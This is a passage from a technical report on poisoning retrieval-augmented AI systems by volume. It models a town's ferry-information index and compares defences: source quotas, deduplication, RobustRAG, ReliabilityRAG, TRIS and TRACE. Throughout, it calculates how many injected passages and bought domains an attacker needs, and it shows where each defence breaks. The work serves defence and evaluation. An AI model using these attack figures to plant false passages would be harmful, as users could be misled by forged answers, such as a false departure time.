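| Average over questions | 60 | 2.7% | 30% | 45% |

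In a full run with 646 markers, a marker reaches the model for 17 of the 60 questions (28%), close to the calculated 30%. The rate for paraphrased questions is 27%, so the markers don't seem to match only the residents' original wording.

The next table compares the pools, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

| Pool | Questions without a hit | Exposure at m = 12 | m = 646 | m = 1,624 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
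| Harbour | 58 | Under 0.1% | 1% (0–3%) | 3% (0–7%) |
| Crossings | 30 | 3% (1–4%) | 30% (21–39%) | 45% (34–57%) |
| Informed | 12 | 13% (9–18%) | 74% (64–83%) | 80% (70–90%) |

Before the test, the town set an exposure limit of 5% for this topic, because a false departure time could leave someone stranded. General pages about the harbour stay within that limit at the low and middle volumes, and probably at the high one. Pages about winter crossings exceed it at the middle volume, even at the lower end of the interval. The crossings pool stays under 5% up to 24 passages, but the informed pool only up to three.

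Residents' questions about the ferry are easy to guess, so the town should plan for the informed pool. A limit of three passages on the topic would be hard to enforce, and even the low estimate of 12 exceeds it. This result supports keeping newly crawled sites out of answers about departures until the town has a defence.

The town should then repeat the test with the same questions and markers and compare the results question by question. In an example by Miller, pairing results this way reduces the variance of the difference by a third, so the test can detect a smaller improvement with the same 60 questions.

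## Reducing the effect of volume

The harbour town can lower its exposure by reducing the number of injected passages in its index (m) or the chance that each one reaches the top-k (p). It can also limit the harm from passages that reach the model anyway, which is the aim of most published defences. Few measurements exist for simpler controls, such as source limits and delayed indexing, so their effects are calculated here from the exposure formula.

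### Fewer effective passages

Limiting the number of passages admitted from each source directly reduces volume. Suppose an outsider publishes 1,000 passages across 10 domains, and each passage independently has p = 0.001. Exposure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the town admits only one passage per domain, m falls to 10 and exposure falls to 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

Buying more domains restores the risk. The next table uses the earlier assumption of $100 for a domain and a year's hosting.

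| Domains | Cost | Exposure with 1 passage admitted per domain | With 20 per domain | With all 100 per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 9.5% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An attacker needs about 693 passages for an even chance of exposure. Without a limit on passages per domain, seven domains can hold that many. A limit of one passage per domain raises the number of domains needed to about 693, which makes the attack about 100 times as expensive but still possible.

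It protects much less when p is high. In the specimen test, four passages by writers who had read real questions pushed exposure past the town's 5% limit. Four domains would cost $400.

Applying the limit to each owner instead of each domain makes it harder to get around. At p = 0.001, one passage from each of the Pravda network's 150 websites would give an exposure of 14%, while one passage for the whole network would give 0.1%. But owners often hide their registration details, so the town would have to infer ownership from shared text or hosting, and it would sometimes group unrelated sites.

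The limit has to apply when passages enter the index. Showing at most one result per domain at search time prevents one domain from filling the top-k, but all 1,000 passages remain candidates for that result, so exposure stays at 63%.

A strict limit on passages per domain also removes good material. A limit of one would remove nearly all of the ferry company's website, so official sites need an exemption. It would also remove nearly all of an honest local-history site with 300 pages, unless someone at the town reviewed the site and added it to the exempt list.

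Deduplication limits each template to one place in the top-k, which leaves room for clean evidence, but it may hardly change exposure. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages from 20 templates, exposure is 2% both before and after deduplication. When the template accounts for only half of the variation in scores, however, deduplication cuts exposure from 44% to 2%, provided the software still recognises the passages as copies.

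Official documents can also be near-copies of one another. The town's winter timetable changes by only a few numbers each year, so careless deduplication could keep last year's version and discard the current one. Removing extra copies of clean passages also lowers the entry threshold that those copies had raised.

Delayed indexing gives other people time to remove bad text before the town copies it. Suppose 1,000 bad edits to Wikipedia would each become one passage with p = 0.001. At the correction rates that Carlini and colleagues estimated, a five-minute wait leaves 500 of them and an exposure of 39%, while a one-day wait leaves 100 and an exposure of 9.5%. The one-day wait also delays good passages, so urgent notices need a direct feed from the ferry company. A delay does little against pages on the outsider's own site or plausible errors.

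The town can also keep passages from unknown sources but subtract a fixed amount from their scores. This requires provenance, a record of who published each passage and how it reached the index. Suppose the entry threshold is three standard deviations above the injected passages' mean score. If scores are normally distributed, a penalty of one standard deviation cuts p from 0.13% to 0.0032%, so 1,000 penalised passages have about the same effect as 23 unpenalised ones. With an exponential tail, they would have about the same effect as 370.

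The same penalty applies to legitimate pages from unknown sites. In the ferry index, the penalty of one standard deviation is 0.08, so a helpful blog post that scored 0.82 would drop to 0.74 and lose its place to the summer timetable, which scored 0.78.

### The limit of checks at admission

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied a check meant to catch poisoned documents as they arrive. It compares each new document with a fixed set of reference questions and rejects any document that would rank highly for too many of them. They set it to reject 1% of legitimate documents.

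The check left 50.6% of 10,200 targeted queries open to a single injected document. Queries far from the collection's usual subjects were open more often (60.9%) than queries close to them (38.4%). In a second collection of general web text, the share was 89.9%. The check works against documents that rank for many unrelated questions, but a page about one small ferry ranks for few questions whether it is accurate or false.

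More elaborate checks had the same difficulty. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on groups of new documents, using every measurement available at admission. When the legitimate uploads in the comparison covered equally unusual subjects, it caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also proved that for any check that uses only the new documents and the reference questions, the catch rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between malicious and legitimate groups. That distance is 0 when the two have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. The bound doesn't apply to checks that use a document's source or the questions people ask later.

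Monitoring after admission did much better in their test. The monitor flags recently added passages that dominate the results for very few distinct questions. In a comparison with 300 legitimate uploads, it caught all 300 attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The signal is weaker for questions that many people ask, so monitoring would help less with a question about the last ferry than with one about an obscure subject.

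### A higher entry threshold

Writing better clean passages lowers p without removing anything from the index. Suppose the town adds two short official notices to the toy ferry index, both about the last winter departure, and they score 0.95 and 0.92 for the winter question. With k = 3, the entry threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.92.

For the earlier injected passages about winter crossings, the number needed for an even chance of retrieval rises from about 510 to about 680,000 if scores are normally distributed, but only from 37 to about 220 if they have an exponential tail. The town should therefore record the new threshold and count marker hits again instead of relying on either estimate.

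The two notices also push the icy-weather notice, which scores 0.90, out of the top three. A slightly larger k would restore that notice but would lower the threshold again. Even when a false passage reaches the model, the extra evidence makes a wrong answer less likely, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Reranking can remove loosely relevant passages, but it can't distinguish a false departure time from a true one. Neither can the word-overlap filter or the diversity reranking that Sung and colleagues tested.

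*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that change how the retriever scores documents. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, and ranks documents by how often their combinations reach the top results. RAGMask hides short stretches of text in turn and discards any stretch whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question. Both methods reduced exposure to injected passages across two question sets and four retrievers. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, but RAGMask lost fewer relevant results.

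RAGPart's guarantee weakens as the number of malicious documents grows. If each document is split into five fragments, two of them poisoned, then three of the ten possible three-fragment combinations contain both poisoned fragments and count as poisoned. The guarantee holds only if that share is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of malicious documents, so it holds for two documents (30% against a limit of 33%) but not for three (a limit of 25%). Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a plain false statement that is relevant to the question, which is the usual form of passages written in volume.

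A quota for trusted sources is simpler, and it limits injected passages however many an outsider adds. Suppose the search sends ten passages to the model, and at most one may come from a source open to outsiders. An injected passage has to meet the normal threshold for entry and also outrank the best clean passage from the open sources. If it succeeds, the other nine passages still come from sources the town has vetted.

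The quota gives users less information on questions that only open sources cover. A resident who asks what passengers think of the ferry would get one review instead of several, so the town might apply the quota only to topics where a wrong answer could do harm.

### Answering from separate passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that keeps a false passage from influencing how the model reads the others. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In one version, software then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, and the model writes the final response from the frequent keywords alone. One false passage can therefore raise any keyword's count by at most one.

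Most of the tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. RobustRAG reduced attack success from over 90% to about 10%. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained.

In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the question from each retrieved passage alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then gives the first model only the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. When several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. Ten passages require ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and a final answer.

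Shen and colleagues prove that their method is very likely to select no malicious passages if at most a fifth of the retrieved passages are malicious, the contradiction checker makes few errors, and k is large enough. With a perfect checker, the method keeps exactly the clean passages as long as they form a majority. In their experiments, the method was more robust than earlier ones and kept its accuracy when there was no attack.

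Volume can break the assumption behind both defences, that at most a fifth of the retrieved passages are malicious. With k = 10, that limit is two passages. If 1,000 independent passages each have p = 0.001 of beating the entry threshold, three or more will beat it for about 8% of questions. With 5,000 passages, that share rises to about 88%. These figures are upper limits, because some of those passages may still miss the top ten when better injected passages rank above them. Near-duplicates reach the model together more often than independent passages do.

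Clean passages that don't answer the question offer little protection. Suppose the top ten contains the true winter timetable, two false notices and seven passages without information about the last departure. If the answers from those seven contradict neither the timetable nor the notices, the largest consistent set is the seven plus the two false notices, and ReliabilityRAG would discard the true timetable. Xiang and colleagues likewise consider the problem solvable only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones, and Pathak and Sharma point out that combining separate answers can't limit an attack that has filled the whole top-k.

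A quota on passages from open sources can restore the assumption. If at most one in ten retrieved passages comes from these sources, a volume attack through them can't get more malicious passages retrieved than RobustRAG's main tests allowed. The town still has to make sure at least two trusted passages state the departure time.

ReliabilityRAG also treats a high rank as a sign of trustworthiness. That is reasonable for web search engines, which have filtered spam for years, but not for a plain embedding index. The method can use explicit reliability weights instead, so an operator with provenance records could supply weights based on them.

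### Clustering and filtering retrieved passages

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer filter between the search and the language model. The clustering layer re-embeds the retrieved passages with a different model, sorts them into three clusters, and keeps the largest. The overlap layer discards passages whose opening words closely match the question. The consistency layer has a language model answer the question without any passages, then drops passages that clearly contradict its answer. By default, the consistency layer runs only when the other two disagree.

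The main test used 100 questions from each of three sets, five injected passages per question and k = 50. The table gives results for the clustering and overlap layers.

| Question set | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack, undefended | Correct under attack, with TRIS | Attacker's answer, undefended | Attacker's answer, with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76% | 33% | 74% | 67% | 3% |
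| HotpotQA | 74% | 13% | 58% | 87% | 14% |
| MS MARCO | 82% | 32% | 76% | 64% | 4% |

Accuracy under attack was 2, 16 and 6 percentage points lower than without one. TrustRAG, an earlier defence, did about as well on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but on MS MARCO 20% of its answers were the ones the attacker wanted.

Munir and colleagues also varied the number of injected passages per question on Natural Questions. The runs with six or more injected passages used only 25 questions, so each question makes up 4% of the total.

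| Injected passages per question | Attacker's answer, undefended | With TRIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 47% | 8% |
| 3 | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 6% |
| 5 | 66% | 8% |
| 6 | 52% | 4% |
| 10 | 48% | 4% |
| 15 | 52% | 4% |
| 20 | 56% | 4% |

One false passage among 50 changed no answers, whereas in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single *PoisonedRAG* passage among five succeeded more than half the time. The additional passages may have diluted the false one, but the jump from 0% with one false passage to 47% with two is abrupt enough to need replication. With 6 to 20 injected passages, the defended system answered only 44% to 48% of questions correctly, compared with 74% in the main test. The smaller sample may explain part of that gap.

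These results offer only limited reassurance about poisoning by volume. The overlap layer alone cut the attacker's answers on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, because the injected passages opened with the question. Passages written without knowledge of the question won't open with it. The clustering layer keeps the largest cluster, a form of majority rule, and even 20 injected passages are a minority of 50.

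In another test, the injected passages paraphrased the question. The attacker's answer appeared for 32% of questions from Natural Questions with the clustering and overlap layers, compared with 45% without a defence. The clustering layer removed an average of 17 passages per question. It appears to have removed about half of the injected passages and a third of the clean ones, judging by how many injected passages survived. Adding the consistency layer reduced the rate of attacker's answers to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

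The consistency layer depends on what the language model already knows. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the layer made no judgement and kept every passage. A small ferry's timetable is probably just as unfamiliar to the model, so this layer would do little to protect the harbour town.

The sieve failed at k = 5, where the attacker's answer appeared for 85% to 93% of questions, compared with 3% to 4% from k = 10 upward. Munir and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable clusters when there are so few passages. Another likely reason is that the five injected passages filled the whole top five, leaving no clean evidence to keep.

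The two sieve layers that need less compute take about 0.35 seconds per question. RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 calls to the language model per question in the same study. In a comparison on 30 questions from Natural Questions, RobustRAG's best setting gave the attacker's answer to 6.7% of questions and the correct answer to 36.7%. Munir and colleagues used a simplified version of RobustRAG's keyword step, which may have lowered its accuracy.

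### Detecting agreement among passages

Several passages that make the same false claim leave a pattern that software can look for. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that measures which words in each retrieved passage most influence the model's answer. TRACE raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across passages. In its balanced setting, it examines a candidate phrase further only if the phrase appears in at least four passages.

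| Injected passages among five retrieved | Alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 88% |

An alarm was no more likely with one injected passage than with none. At least four passages must share a phrase to trigger an alarm, so a phrase found only in the injected passage can't do so, and any alarm must come from words that the clean passages share. Volume attacks with loosely relevant text often get only one passage into the top-k, so they are hard to detect this way.

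Looser settings raised the alarm rate to 68% for one injected passage and 90% for three. With one injected passage, however, TRACE identified part of the attacker's answer in only 7.6% of cases, so most of those alarms flagged other words.

Retrieving more passages creates more chance repetitions. With the balanced setting unchanged, the false-alarm rate rose from 13% at k = 5 to 58% at k = 10 and 85% at k = 20. Agreement among honest sources causes false alarms too. For 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. An operator who adds clean coverage to protect a topic may therefore set off this detector more often.

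False alarms also outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions retrieved five injected passages each and the rest retrieved none, TRACE would raise about 88 correct alarms and 1,300 false ones. Blocking every flagged result would remove far more good passages than bad ones. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only for initial screening.

The second layer of *RAGuard* filters passages by their influence on the answer rather than by agreement. It generates the answer once with all the retrieved passages and once with each passage left out, then removes the passage whose absence most changes the answer or reduces the model's uncertainty. At a poison fraction of 10%, adding this layer to the trained retriever cut attack success from 7.2% to zero. The rate at which the gold passage appeared in the top five stayed within three percentage points of its level without poisoning.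 With k = 5, each question requires six generations before the final answer.

By default, the filter removes only one passage. If two passages give the same false departure time, leaving out either one may not change the answer, so the filter could remove the true timetable instead.

### Order of adoption

The operator of a public web index can't know how many domains an attacker will buy, so controls that work at any volume should come first. After adding each control, the operator can repeat the marker test with the same questions to decide whether the next one is worth adding.

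1. Record the source of every passage and process deletions promptly. For topics where a wrong answer could do harm, allow open sources at most one place in ten, or exclude them.
2. Find the questions with the lowest entry thresholds and publish clean passages that answer them. At least two trusted passages should state each critical fact.
3. Limit the number of passages per owner for unvetted sites, remove near-duplicates, and hold new sites back for a trial period. These steps make volume more expensive and reduce crowding.
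4. Add a reranker, and answer from separate passages on the most sensitive topics. By this stage the quota keeps false passages from open sources in the minority.
5. Use detectors to choose results for staff to review, not to block answers automatically.

For ferry departures, the harbour town could stop after the second step if it excludes open sources from that topic. It would still want the third step for subjects such as local history, where volunteers supply much of the useful material.

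A company wiki has fewer writers, and the company knows who they are. The company should first separate employees' pages from support tickets and uploads, which can come from outsiders. It can give tickets their own index or limit them to one place in the results. It should also restrict who can edit the few pages that state prices, safety rules or payment details, and give those pages priority in the ranking.

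The next measure is to limit how many pages each account can add, because someone who steals an account can write as freely as its owner. At 20 new pages a day and seven passages per page, someone who misuses an account for two days adds 280 passages. If all of them concern one topic and p is 0.001, exposure is 24%. A limit of five pages a day reduces it to 6.8%. Employees who import old documents will need a temporary exception.

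Deduplication is useful on a wiki even without an attack, because outdated copies of a policy can also mislead the model. Delaying all new pages would be more disruptive than on the public web, because colleagues expect to find a page soon after someone writes it, so a delay makes sense only for new accounts. Answering from separate passages should come last, because it multiplies the computation needed for every question, and many internal facts appear on only one page, so there would be no majority to rely on.
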